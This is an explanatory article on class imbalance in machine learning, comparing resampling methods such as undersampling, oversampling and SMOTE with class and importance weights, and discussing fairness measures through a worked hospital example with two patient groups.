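# Resampling and reweighting for class imbalance, and who decides whose data counts more

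## Why rare cases are learned badly, and what an example weight does

A data set has class imbalance when one label, such as "ill", is much rarer than another. This happens wherever people use machine learning to look for something unusual, such as a disease, a fraudulent payment or an oil spill in a radar image. A model trained on such data can be right about nearly every case and still fail on the rare ones, which are usually the cases it was built to find. Practitioners correct for this in two main ways. Resampling changes how often examples appear in training, by dropping, repeating or synthesising them. Reweighting leaves the data unchanged and multiplies the error on some examples by a larger factor than on others. Where the examples are people, both methods change whose data counts most in training.

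The models here are classifiers, which take a description of a case (such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results) and return a label or, more often, a probability that the label applies. Someone must choose the threshold, commonly 50%, above which a probability counts as a yes.

### Ten thousand patients

Suppose a hospital wants to predict an illness and has the records of 10,000 patients, who belong to two groups.

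| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 | 10% |
| Group B | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 15% |
| Both | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 | 11% |

A group and a label together define a cell. The example has four cells, and the smallest holds the ill patients in group B.

A model that calls everyone healthy is right about 8,900 patients out of 10,000, an accuracy of 89%, but it finds no one who is ill. This is the accuracy paradox, and it gets worse as illness becomes rarer. If only 100 patients were ill, the same model would be 99% accurate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that stronger imbalance makes it easier to beat a real model's accuracy by calling everyone low risk. Accuracy also counts a missed illness and a false alarm as one error each. They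 note that in medicine the two almost always have different consequences, and the miss is typically worse.

Nobody would knowingly deploy the everyone-healthy model. But ordinary training drifts towards milder versions of it, because of the quantity it minimises.

### The weight and the gradient step

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's prediction is on one example. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. If a model gives a patient an 11% chance of illness, the loss is about 0.12 if the patient turns out healthy and 2.2 if the patient turns out ill. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model's adjustable numbers, written together as θ, so that the average loss over the n training examples is as small as possible. The weighted version puts a factor in front of each loss:

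$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ is its example weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives back the ordinary average.

Training lowers this sum in small steps. For each example the gradient ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in which a small change of θ would raise that example's loss fastest. A step moves θ the opposite way, with all the examples added together:

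$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

where η sets the size of the step. The weight multiplies example i's term and nothing else. A patient with weight 3 pulls on the model three times as hard as before, exactly as if the record appeared three times in the data, and a patient with weight 0 might as well be absent.

A model with a single adjustable number shows the effect. It gives every patient the same probability of illness, p. Under cross-entropy, each ill patient pulls p up with force 1 − p, and each healthy patient pulls it down with force p. At p = 50%, each patient pulls equally hard, but the 8,900 healthy patients outnumber the 1,100 ill ones, so p falls. It settles where 1,100 × (1 − p) = 8,900 × p, which is 11%. If every ill patient gets weight 2, p settles at 2,200 / 11,100, or about 20%. Doubling every patient's weight would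 leave p at 11%, because only relative weights matter. Giving one patient more influence therefore reduces the influence of all the others.

A prediction of 11% is reasonable for a patient about whom the model knows nothing. It becomes "everyone is healthy" only when someone applies a 50% threshold. A larger model has features that would separate the ill from the healthy, but the same imbalance in the gradients delays its use of them. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) describes a "minority initial drop", in which early training steps lower the majority's loss by more than they raise the minority's, so the average loss improves while performance on the rare class gets worse. The model learns the rare class only once the majority's gradients have become small.

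In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small image network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

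The pattern holds well beyond digits. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 imbalanced data sets. Typically, accuracy on the rare training examples fell to 0% in the first passes through the data, while accuracy on the common class reached at least 99% within three passes. The networks eventually fitted nearly all the rare examples, but on new data they still recognised rare cases less reliably than common ones. Mustapha and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the networks had fitted the few rare examples without learning what they had in common.

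### A small share and a small count

A high ratio of common to rare cases does not always cause this. The network had no trouble learning one of the most imbalanced of those 30 data sets, with about 110 common examples for every rare one, because the two classes barely overlap. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) reports more generally that even a very high ratio does little harm if the classes are well separated and the training set has enough examples of each.

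Whether a data set has enough rare cases depends on their number rather than their share of the data. Logistic regression, a standard model, turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Statisticians normally expect the error in its estimated coefficients to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the size of the whole data set. Wang (2020) proved in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* that when one class is very rare, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of rare cases. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the result beyond models that are linear in the features.

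Group B has 300 ill patients and 1,700 healthy people. If it had 200,000 healthy people instead, the ill patients' share would be tiny, but the data would contain at least as much information about the illness. If the hospital had records of only 200 people from group B, 30 of them ill, the share would still be 15%, but a model fitted to group B alone would have coefficients roughly three times as uncertain (√10 ≈ 3.2). Wang's theorem concerns the limit of very rare events, so at 15% this is a rough guide. A weight can make up for the small influence that a small share has on the fit, but it can't supply the information missing from a small count. Giving 30 patients a weight of 10 gives them the influence of 300, but the model is still fitted to the same 30 people, including whatever is unusual about them.

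A small count also makes a model's failure rate hard to estimate. If a model misses half of 300 ill patients in a test, the true miss rate is probably between about 44% and 56%. If it misses half of 30, the range is roughly 32% to 68%.

### Three imbalances that need different corrections

The hospital's data are uneven in three ways, and a weight that corrects one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

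There are 1,100 ill patients and 8,900 healthy ones. Correcting this class imbalance gives every ill patient the same larger weight, whichever group they belong to. However large that weight is, group B's ill patients still account for only 27% of the ill patients' total weight.

The hospital's group imbalance is 8,000 people in group A against 2,000 in group B. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) express the expected loss over a population as the average of the groups' losses, weighted by each group's share. For the hospital, that is 0.8 times A's loss plus 0.2 times B's, so a small reduction in A's loss offsets an increase four times as large in B's. Giving everyone in group B a weight of 4 makes the two groups count equally, but the ill remain a small minority in both.

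Whether the smaller group suffers depends on whether it needs different predictions. Suppose a test result is equally common in both groups, but 40% of the people in A who get it are ill, compared with 65% in B. If B makes up 20% of patients, a model without access to group membership finds that 45% of all patients with this result are ill, and at a 50% threshold it classifies them all as healthy. If the groups were equal in size, the figure would be 52.5% and the model would classify them all as ill. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove more generally that shifting the mix towards group B raises the predicted odds exactly where a person in B is more likely to be a positive case than a person in A with the same features.

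Experiments show that the damage varies. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models that had already had some training, using data sets of fixed size and varying one subgroup's share from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the further training included any, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none of them.

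The third imbalance is the difference in base rates, 10% ill in group A and 15% in group B. Neither correction above removes it. Weighting by group leaves both rates unchanged, and weighting by label raises both. Removing the difference requires weights that differ by cell. For example, giving the ill patients in group A a weight of about 1.59 raises A's weighted rate to 15%. This adds weight to patients in the larger group, whereas the correction for group imbalance added weight to the smaller one.

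It is also unclear whether to remove it. Breast cancer really is more common in women than in men, but Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that recorded rates of postpartum depression may partly reflect who gets screened. A hospital cannot tell from the training data alone which situation it is in.

So it matters which imbalance one is correcting. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) makes the point that when only the groups' proportions are off, the correction has to be made by group, because weighting by label will not fix them. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 data sets. The methods improved results for the worst-served subgroups under only some kinds of imbalance.

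### Measuring who gets missed

Since accuracy hides the failure, people use other measures. The false negative rate is the share of ill patients whom the model misses. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is one minus the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags as ill. A model that labels everyone healthy has a false negative rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%.

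Two more measures evaluate the predicted probabilities directly, without a threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for a model that can't tell them apart and 1 for a model that separates them perfectly. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% probability are ill.

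A model can be well calibrated without having a high AUC, and vice versa. A model that gives all 10,000 patients a probability of 11% is perfectly calibrated overall, though not within either group, and its AUC is 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was a strong 0.91, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. They observe that dividing all those probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery.

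Fairness measures compare groups. Demographic parity holds if the model flags the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It holds if the true positive rate, and therefore the false negative rate, is the same in each group. Their stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires equal false positive rates. They object to demographic parity because a perfect predictor can violate it. In the hospital, a perfect predictor would flag 10% of group A and 15% of group B. The everyone-healthy model meets all three criteria because it flags nobody in either group, even though it misses every sick patient.

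A more realistic model shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose it produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 200 of 800 | 150 of 300 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 360 of 7,200 | 85 of 1,700 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of the group flagged | 12% | 11.75% |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 62.5% | 63.8% |

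Its accuracy is 92%, and it is within a quarter of a percentage point of demographic parity. It also misses ill people in group B at twice the rate it does in group A.

Some of these gaps follow from arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2017 result by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who showed that, for any classifier, one equation links a group's base rate, its two error rates and its positive predictive value (the last row of the table). If the base rate is 10% in group A and 15% in group B, a model with the same false negative rate and predictive value in both groups must have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high in group B, unless it makes no false alarms or finds no one. Somebody therefore has to choose which measure to equalise, depending on the use. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads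 to a second look. Equal false positive rates may matter more for a decision to detain someone, because a false positive is a person held who would not have offended.

The hospital has a choice of this kind even if its total number of errors is fixed. A second model could raise the same false alarms as the first and also miss 350 ill patients, but with 255 of them in group A and 95 in group B, about 32% of the ill in each group. It would be exactly as accurate as the first model, but would find 55 more ill people in group B and miss 55 more in group A. Extra weight on the ill patients in group B would tend to push training from the first model towards the second.

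## Undersampling, oversampling and synthetic examples

The hospital can resample its records by dropping healthy patients, repeating ill ones or inventing new ill ones. The best-known way to invent patients is SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique. The table shows the result of using each of the three methods to bring the hospital's 1,100 ill and 8,900 healthy patients to roughly equal numbers. An even split is a common default, but the hospital could just as well stop at one ill patient for every three healthy ones.

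| Rows in training | Original | Random undersampling | Random oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 800 | 800 | about 6,470 | 800 + 5,600 invented |
| Ill, group B | 300 | 300 | about 2,430 | 300 + 2,100 invented |
| Healthy, group A | 7,200 | about 890 | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Healthy, group B | 1,700 | about 210 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,200 | 17,800 | 17,700 |

### Dropping healthy patients

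Random undersampling keeps every ill patient, picks 1,100 healthy ones at random and discards the other 7,800. Training gets faster, but the model never sees 88% of the healthy patients. Some of those discarded will have had test results much like those of ill patients, and the model could have learned from them to avoid false alarms.

The random draw ignores groups, so the gap in base rates remains. About 47% of group A's remaining records belong to ill patients, compared with 59% of group B's. If the hospital wanted four equal cells, it would have to cut each one to 300 records, the size of the smallest. That would leave 1,200 records and discard 500 of the 800 records of ill patients in group A, even though the hospital is short of records of ill patients.

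An undersampling ensemble uses much of the data that a single draw discards. The hospital repeats the draw many times, trains a separate model on each set of 1,100 healthy patients together with all the ill ones, and averages the predictions. After ten draws, about 27% of the healthy patients have not been used to train any model, but after a hundred, nearly all have. EasyEnsemble and UnderBagging draw at random. Balance Cascade and Self-paced Ensemble use the predictions of the models trained so far to pick the more informative healthy patients.

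Cleaning methods, such as Edited Nearest Neighbours, typically discard fewer records than random undersampling, but they specifically remove patients labelled healthy who most resemble ill patients. This helps if the label was wrong. If the patient really was healthy despite worrying results, the method has deleted a useful counterexample.

### Repeating ill patients

Random oversampling keeps all 10,000 records and adds 7,800 copies, each of a randomly chosen ill patient's record. Ill patients end up with about 8.1 rows on average, but only about four in five get between 5 and 11, and perhaps one patient gets no copies. One patient can therefore have twice as much influence on the model as another with the same illness, purely by chance.

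The copies can also encourage overfitting. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) explains how this happens in a decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether their blood pressure is above 140. Eight identical rows look like a cluster of ill people, so the tree adds questions until it has isolated a tiny region around one person. On mammography data with 260 rare cases among 11,183, heavy copying produced much larger trees than SMOTE did, and the larger trees recognised fewer of the rare cases.

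### Copies and weights agree only on average

The equivalence between a weight of k and k copies of a record is exact if training uses all the data at every step. With random resampling it holds in expectation. Suppose each step draws a single example, and draws example i with probability qᵢ proportional to its weight wᵢ. The expected gradient is then

$$\sum_i q_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}\sum_i w_i\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

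which points in the same direction as the weighted gradient. Undersampling fits the same formula. Each healthy patient stays in with probability 1,100/8,900, which amounts to an expected weight of 0.12 against 1 for the ill. This is the same ratio of 8.1 to 1 that oversampling produces, although any single draw gives 1,100 healthy patients a weight of 1 and the others 0.

Results from decision trees, which learn from all the rows at once, support this. *CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 methods on 73 data sets, using decision trees throughout. It scored the methods partly by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model can find most of the rare cases with few false alarms. The data sets were split into four groups by degree of imbalance, and in every group random copying and weighting by inverse class frequency had average scores within 0.3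 points of each other on a 100-point scale.

Neural networks are different because they usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) showed that resampling and reweighting then produce the same steps on average but with different amounts of noise. Suppose the hospital wants the ill and the healthy to count equally and trains in batches of ten. If it resamples, only about one batch in a thousand has no ill patients. If it reweights, it draws batches from the original records, and 31% of them have none. Each ill patient's gradient is then multiplied by about 4.5, and each healthy patient's by 0.56. As a result, the model moves towards predicting "healthy" for several steps, then moves sharply back when a batch includes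 an ill patient.

An and colleagues put this into a formula. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two classes' shares of the data, a₁ and a₂ the shares they ought to have, and g₁ and g₂ their gradients. The average squared gradient of one draw is

$$\text{resampling: } a_1 g_1^2 + a_2 g_2^2 \qquad\qquad \text{reweighting: } \frac{a_1^2}{f_1}\,g_1^2 + \frac{a_2^2}{f_2}\,g_2^2$$

A rare class has a small f, so its term grows under reweighting. With balanced training, the earlier model that gives everyone the same probability of illness settles at 50%, where the two classes' effects on training cancel. The variance around that point is 0.25 with resampling and 0.64 with reweighting.

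The extra noise can lead a model to the wrong answer. An and colleagues built a toy loss with two valleys, in which the deeper valley belongs to a group that should count for 60% of the loss but supplies only 10% of the data. Reweighting therefore gives that group a weight of 6. With a step size of 0.5, each step on one of its examples covers three times the distance to the bottom of the valley, so the model lands twice as far from the bottom on the other side. A few such steps push it into the shallower valley, where the steps are too small to get it out. With resampling, each step on the same group covers half the distance, and the model settles in the deeper valley. Smaller steps would prevent the overshooting here, but in a second toy example the reweighted model favoured the wrong valley even when the steps were small.

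They also trained a small network to predict which of about 41,000 bank customers would open a deposit account. Roughly one in nine did. Over ten runs, the average AUC was 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with oversampling. Each run made only five passes through the data with one default optimiser, so part of the gap between weights and oversampling may be due to how fast the network learns with each method.

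### Inventing ill patients

SMOTE starts from one ill patient, finds the five other ill patients most similar to that one, and picks one of the five at random. It then places a new ill patient at a random point on the straight line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Suppose the first patient is 48 with a systolic blood pressure of 160, the second is 68 with a pressure of 120, and λ comes out as 0.4. The new patient's age is 48 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, and their blood pressure is 160 − 0.4 × 40 = 144. If the hospital makes seven of these from each ill patient, it gets 7,700 people who never existed. (The table counts each of them under the group of the patient from whom SMOTE started.)

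Chawla and colleagues wanted the new points to fill the space between real cases, so that a decision tree would learn one broad region instead of many tiny ones. But that space may contain mostly healthy people. Suppose the illness takes two forms, one in younger people with high blood pressure and one in older people with low blood pressure, while 56-year-olds with a pressure of 144 are nearly all healthy. SMOTE has then put an "ill" patient among healthy ones. It looks for neighbours only among the ill, so it doesn't check whether healthy people lie between them. The risk grows as ill patients get scarcer, because the five nearest ones are then farther away.

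The hospital can check for this by hiding some of its healthy patients, running SMOTE on the rest, and counting how many invented patients are closest to a hidden healthy one. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the method, reports that one research group ran this test and found that it happened often. Other groups have yet to confirm the finding.

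The line can also join patients from different groups. If the data record group A as 0 and group B as 1, a point 40% of the way from a patient in A to one in B gets a group value of 0.4. Chawla and colleagues' version for mixed data instead gives the new patient the most common category among the neighbours. Since 73% of the hospital's ill patients are in group A, invented patients generated from an ill patient in B may well be labelled A. There is little evidence on how this affects the groups. Intharah and colleagues found five health-care studies that compared a gap between groups with and without oversampling. The gap shrank in four, and the fifth had mixed results.

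Later variants mostly change where the new points go. Borderline-SMOTE concentrates them near the boundary between ill and healthy patients (Liu and Luo, 2026, *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*), while ADASYN makes more of them around ill patients in regions that are hard to predict. These are also the places where an invented patient is most likely to land among healthy ones. Plain SMOTE may add very little. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that, as the number of original cases grows, SMOTE with the usual five neighbours comes close to copying them.

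Generative models are trained to learn what ill patients look like in general and then sample new ones, rather than drawing lines between pairs of patients. Some methods also learn how many to make for each cell. CTGAN trains two networks against each other, one to produce artificial records and the other to tell them from real ones. TabDDPM starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible record remains. Liu and Luo note that such models often produce better synthetic records but typically need much more computing power and more training data. The need for data is a problem because these models are used when there are too few ill patients. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* included generative models in a test of ten strategies on 13 data sets. On most of the data sets, a good learner with no rebalancing was competitive.

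Sharing SMOTE's synthetic records in place of patient data can expose the real records of the rare class, the people who are ill. *SMOTE and Mirrors* (2025) describes an attack that needs only the synthetic records. Each one lies on a line between two real records, so three that line up reveal the line, and the point where several such lines cross is a real record. According to Intharah and colleagues, the attack recovered 85% of the real rare-class records on average, and everything it recovered was real. It recovered all of them where common cases outnumbered rare ones by at least 20 to 1.

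### What the comparisons found

Many published results on SMOTE deserve suspicion. Intharah and colleagues examined 69 papers that proposed methods for imbalanced data, and 68 reported that their own method was the best. They also read 110 applications of SMOTE in full and found that 46 had resampled the whole data set before setting aside the test cases. A model can then train on near-copies of patients in its test set. More than 20 studies that predicted preterm birth had near-perfect scores because of this error, and the scores fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

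The early gains from SMOTE were modest. Chawla and colleagues compared SMOTE plus undersampling with undersampling alone, using decision trees on eight data sets. Even with the best amount of SMOTE picked for each data set, AUC rose by at most 0.008. In 2019, György Kovács compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets. According to Intharah and colleagues' summary, SMOTE raised the average AUC of decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881 compared with no oversampling, but the best variant beat plain SMOTE by at most 0.009 for any type of model.

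In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) argued that results like Kovács's depended on weak models and on settings chosen by looking at the test results. They tried five oversampling methods with seven types of model on 73 data sets and chose the settings on separate validation data. SMOTE still raised the AUC of decision trees, from 0.790 to 0.808. It did not improve CatBoost, a stronger model that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. CatBoost scored 0.889 without SMOTE and 0.887 with it, both well above the decision trees' score with SMOTE.

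Elor and Averbuch-Elor did find a large gain for CatBoost on a different measure, the F1 score. F1 combines the share of rare cases that a model finds with the share of the cases it flags that are actually rare, so it depends on the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 50%, SMOTE raised CatBoost's F1 from 0.444 to 0.529, and plain copying raised it to 0.525. But tuning the threshold without changing the data raised F1 to 0.532. Oversampling had mostly made the model more likely to flag a case as rare. It also cut CatBoost's average loss on rare cases by 19% and raised it on common cases by 44%.

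Intharah and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 when they compared SMOTE with no resampling across many pairs of a data set and a model. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the pairs on the G-mean, which is the square root of the true positive rate times the true negative rate and again depends on the threshold. It did better in 49.7% on AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and in only 34.3% on AUPRC. With two strong tree-based models, tuning the threshold beat SMOTE even on the G-mean. Still, with one of those models, SMOTE improved AUPRC by more than 0.01 in 10 of 30 families of related tasks and lowered it by that much in 5.

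They also tested TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Without resampling, it ranked cases better than both tree-based models. SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017.

Undersampling shows most clearly how much a method's apparent benefit depends on the measure. On the six most imbalanced data sets in CLIMB, where common cases outnumbered rare ones by more than 50 to 1, a single random undersampling raised balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, from 74.6% to 81.8%. It also cut AUPRC from 42.6 to 18.9. The models found more of the rare cases but raised many more false alarms. A hospital might accept that trade if it can follow up every alarm with a cheap second test, but it should not if the follow-up is surgery.

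Undersampling ensembles look much better. Self-paced Ensemble reached an AUPRC of 57.5 on the same six data sets. However, the baseline in CLIMB was a single decision tree, while each ensemble had a hundred, and averaging many trees helps whether or not the data are balanced. Liu and Luo's benchmark is a fairer test because its baseline was XGBoost, a strong model of the same kind as CatBoost. On 34 two-class data sets, XGBoost alone averaged an F1 of 60.9 out of 100. The simple resampling methods averaged 60.8, and Self-paced Ensemble scored 73.9. Liu and Luo did not test a tuned threshold, though, so some of that lead might disappear if XGBoost had one.

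Resampling did better on the 23 data sets with three or more classes. SMOTE had the highest F1 score, 75.84, but class weights scored 75.83 and plain XGBoost 74.63.

Resampling still helps weaker models such as single decision trees, which a hospital might need because staff can read them. It also helps when nobody can change the threshold, for instance because it is built into an old system. In that case, Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend plain random copying for strong models, since SMOTE and its variants did no better. Undersampling also saves computing time when there are millions of healthy records. But a hospital that needs the probabilities themselves has a reason to avoid all these methods, because a model trained on balanced data overestimates how likely illness is.

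## Class weights and importance weights

A hospital that wants to keep its 10,000 records as they are can balance them with weights instead. The usual recipe gives every class the same total weight. With n records and K classes, each class gets n/K, which its n_c members share equally:

$$w_c = \frac{n}{K\,n_c}$$

An ill patient gets a weight of 10,000 / (2 × 1,100) = 4.55, and a healthy one gets 10,000 / (2 × 8,900) = 0.56. The ratio of the two weights is 8.09, the number of healthy patients per ill patient.

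Many people apply these weights just by choosing the "balanced" setting in scikit-learn, a popular Python library whose *compute_class_weight* function then uses this formula. The documentation describes the formula as inspired by King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), but King and Zeng used weights for nearly the opposite purpose.

King and Zeng studied wars using 303,814 records, each describing a pair of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They advised researchers to save money by collecting all the wars and only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting for the distortion with weights. If τ is the share of wars in the world and ȳ their share in the sample, each war gets a weight of τ/ȳ and each peaceful pair gets (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ). In a sample with 1,042 of each, a war gets a weight of 0.007 and a peaceful pair 1.99, so the rare cases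 count for less. The "balanced" setting instead sets τ to one half, whatever the true share is, which gives the hospital's weights (0.5/0.11 = 4.55).

### Weights that grow more slowly

Inverse-frequency weights can become extreme when a class has very few examples. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, proposed a milder version. They reason that new examples increasingly repeat old ones. Suppose a class contains N distinct kinds of example, and the first n − 1 examples cover E_{n−1} of them on average. The next example repeats a covered kind with probability E_{n−1}/N and otherwise adds a new one, so

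$$E_n = 1 + \frac{N-1}{N}\,E_{n-1} = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Cui and colleagues call E_n the effective number of samples and make each class's weight proportional to 1/E_n. If N is 1,000, so that β is 0.999, the 1,100 ill patients have an effective number of 667 and the 8,900 healthy ones just under 1,000. An ill patient then counts 1.5 times as much as a healthy one. The table compares this with other choices, including the inverse square root of frequency, which some earlier researchers used.

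| Weights | Ill patient's weight relative to a healthy one | Ill patients' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11% |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 1.50 | 16% |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 2.84 | 26% |
| Effective number, β = 0.9999 | 5.66 | 41% |
| Inverse frequency | 8.09 | 50% |

Nobody knows N for a real class. Cui and colleagues use the same β for every class and pick the value that works best in validation, so in practice β is a hyperparameter that sets the weighting anywhere from none to inverse-frequency.

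The best value of β, which moves the weights from equal toward inverse frequency as it increases, varies a lot between datasets. Cui and colleagues took CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and removed images until the largest class had 200 times as many as the smallest. On a balanced test set, a network trained without weights was 34.8% accurate. With β at 0.9, which never lets one class's weight exceed ten times another's, accuracy was 35.7%. With β at 0.9999, which is almost inverse frequency for classes this small, it fell to 25.5%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten broader classes, a β of 0.9999 raised accuracy from 65.7% to 68.9%.

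Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to narrower classes having fewer distinct kinds of image. A simpler explanation is that the smallest class in CIFAR-10 still had about 25 images, while the smallest in CIFAR-100 had two or three. Giving two images 200 times as much weight mostly makes the network memorize them.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the CIFAR-100 result in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*. They found 36.8% accuracy without weights, 25.3% with inverse-frequency weights and 39.1% with Cui and colleagues' weights. When the largest class was only 50 times the size of the smallest, inverse-frequency weights raised accuracy from 45.5% to 47.7%.

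### Making one population stand in for another

King and Zeng's correction is a case of a general technique called importance weighting. Suppose the records come from a distribution P, where P(x, y) is the probability that a patient has features x and label y. The hospital plans to use its model on patients from another distribution, Q. It wants to know the average loss under Q, but all its records come from P. Multiplying each loss by Q(x, y)/P(x, y) solves the problem:

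$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell\right] = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)}\,\ell = \sum_{x,y} Q(x,y)\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$$

Weighting each record by Q/P cancels the P in the expected loss. If one kind of patient is three times as common under Q as under P, the records contain a third as many of them as a sample from Q would, and a weight of 3 makes up the difference. The weighted average over the training records is an unbiased estimate of the loss under Q, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. This requires every kind of patient in Q to have some chance of appearing in P. If the records can't include anyone over 90, for example, no weighting can make up for their absence.

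Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace importance weighting to work on importance sampling from 1951. They credit the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) with applying it to training when the mix of features differs between the training data and the cases people use the model on.

Nobody can estimate Q(x, y) for every combination of features and label, so people usually assume that only one part of the distribution changes. Under label shift, the proportion of ill patients changes, but ill and healthy patients each look the same as before. Then P(x | y) cancels from the ratio and the weight is Q(y)/P(y), the same for everyone with a given label. Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but people with the same features are as likely to be ill as before. The weight is then Q(x)/P(x), whatever the label.

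The choice between them can change whose data gains influence. Suppose the hospital opens a clinic where 12.5% of patients are ill, compared with 11% in its records. Under label shift, every ill patient gets a weight of 0.125/0.11 = 1.14 and every healthy one 0.98. But the rate may be higher only because half of the clinic's patients come from group B, compared with 20% in the records. The groups' own rates of 10% and 15% would then average 12.5%. Treating this as covariate shift, with group as the feature, gives everyone in B a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and everyone in A a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. An ill person in group A therefore gains influence under label shift and loses it under covariate shift. Both assumptions fit the clinic's illness rate, so somebody has to check who comes to the clinic.

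A practical advantage of covariate shift is that the weights need no diagnoses from the new clinic. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) points out that comparing the features in the two places is enough. For label shift, Kimura and Hino describe Black Box Shift Estimation, which uses an existing classifier's errors. Take the model from the earlier example, which flags 68.2% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. If it flags 18.9% of patients during an outbreak, then 0.682q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.189, where q is the share who are ill. That gives q = 22%, so ill patients should get a weight of 2 and healthy ones 0.88. The calculation assumes that the model's error rates stay the same, which is true under label shift but not if the outbreak involves a new form of the illness.

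Even correct weights don't always change the result. Under covariate shift, the chance of illness for a given kind of patient is the same in both places. With enough data, a model flexible enough to learn all of these chances correctly would reach the same answer with or without weights. Weights matter when the model is too simple to do this and can fit some patients better only by fitting others worse.

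### How many people a respondent stands for

Survey statisticians use the same ratio. Each respondent's base weight is one divided by their chance of selection, which is the number of people they represent. In *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter in a United Nations handbook, Kalton, Brick and Lê consider a country with 80% of its population in one region and 20% in another, and a survey that interviews 1,000 people in each. If the country has 10 million people, a respondent in the large region represents 8,000 people and one in the small region represents 2,000.

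The people in the small region get the lower weight because the survey oversampled them. A proportional sample of 2,000 would have included only 400 of them, too few for a good estimate of their region. The survey designers therefore interviewed 600 more, and the weights keep those extra interviews from distorting the national average. The hospital, by contrast, starts with too few ill patients and raises their weights afterwards.

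Anyone with a census can check a survey weight, but the hospital's weight of 4.55 can't be checked against a population count. If the records are a fair sample of the hospital's patients, each patient in the data represents the same number of people, and no register contains 4.55 ill patients for every ill patient in the data.

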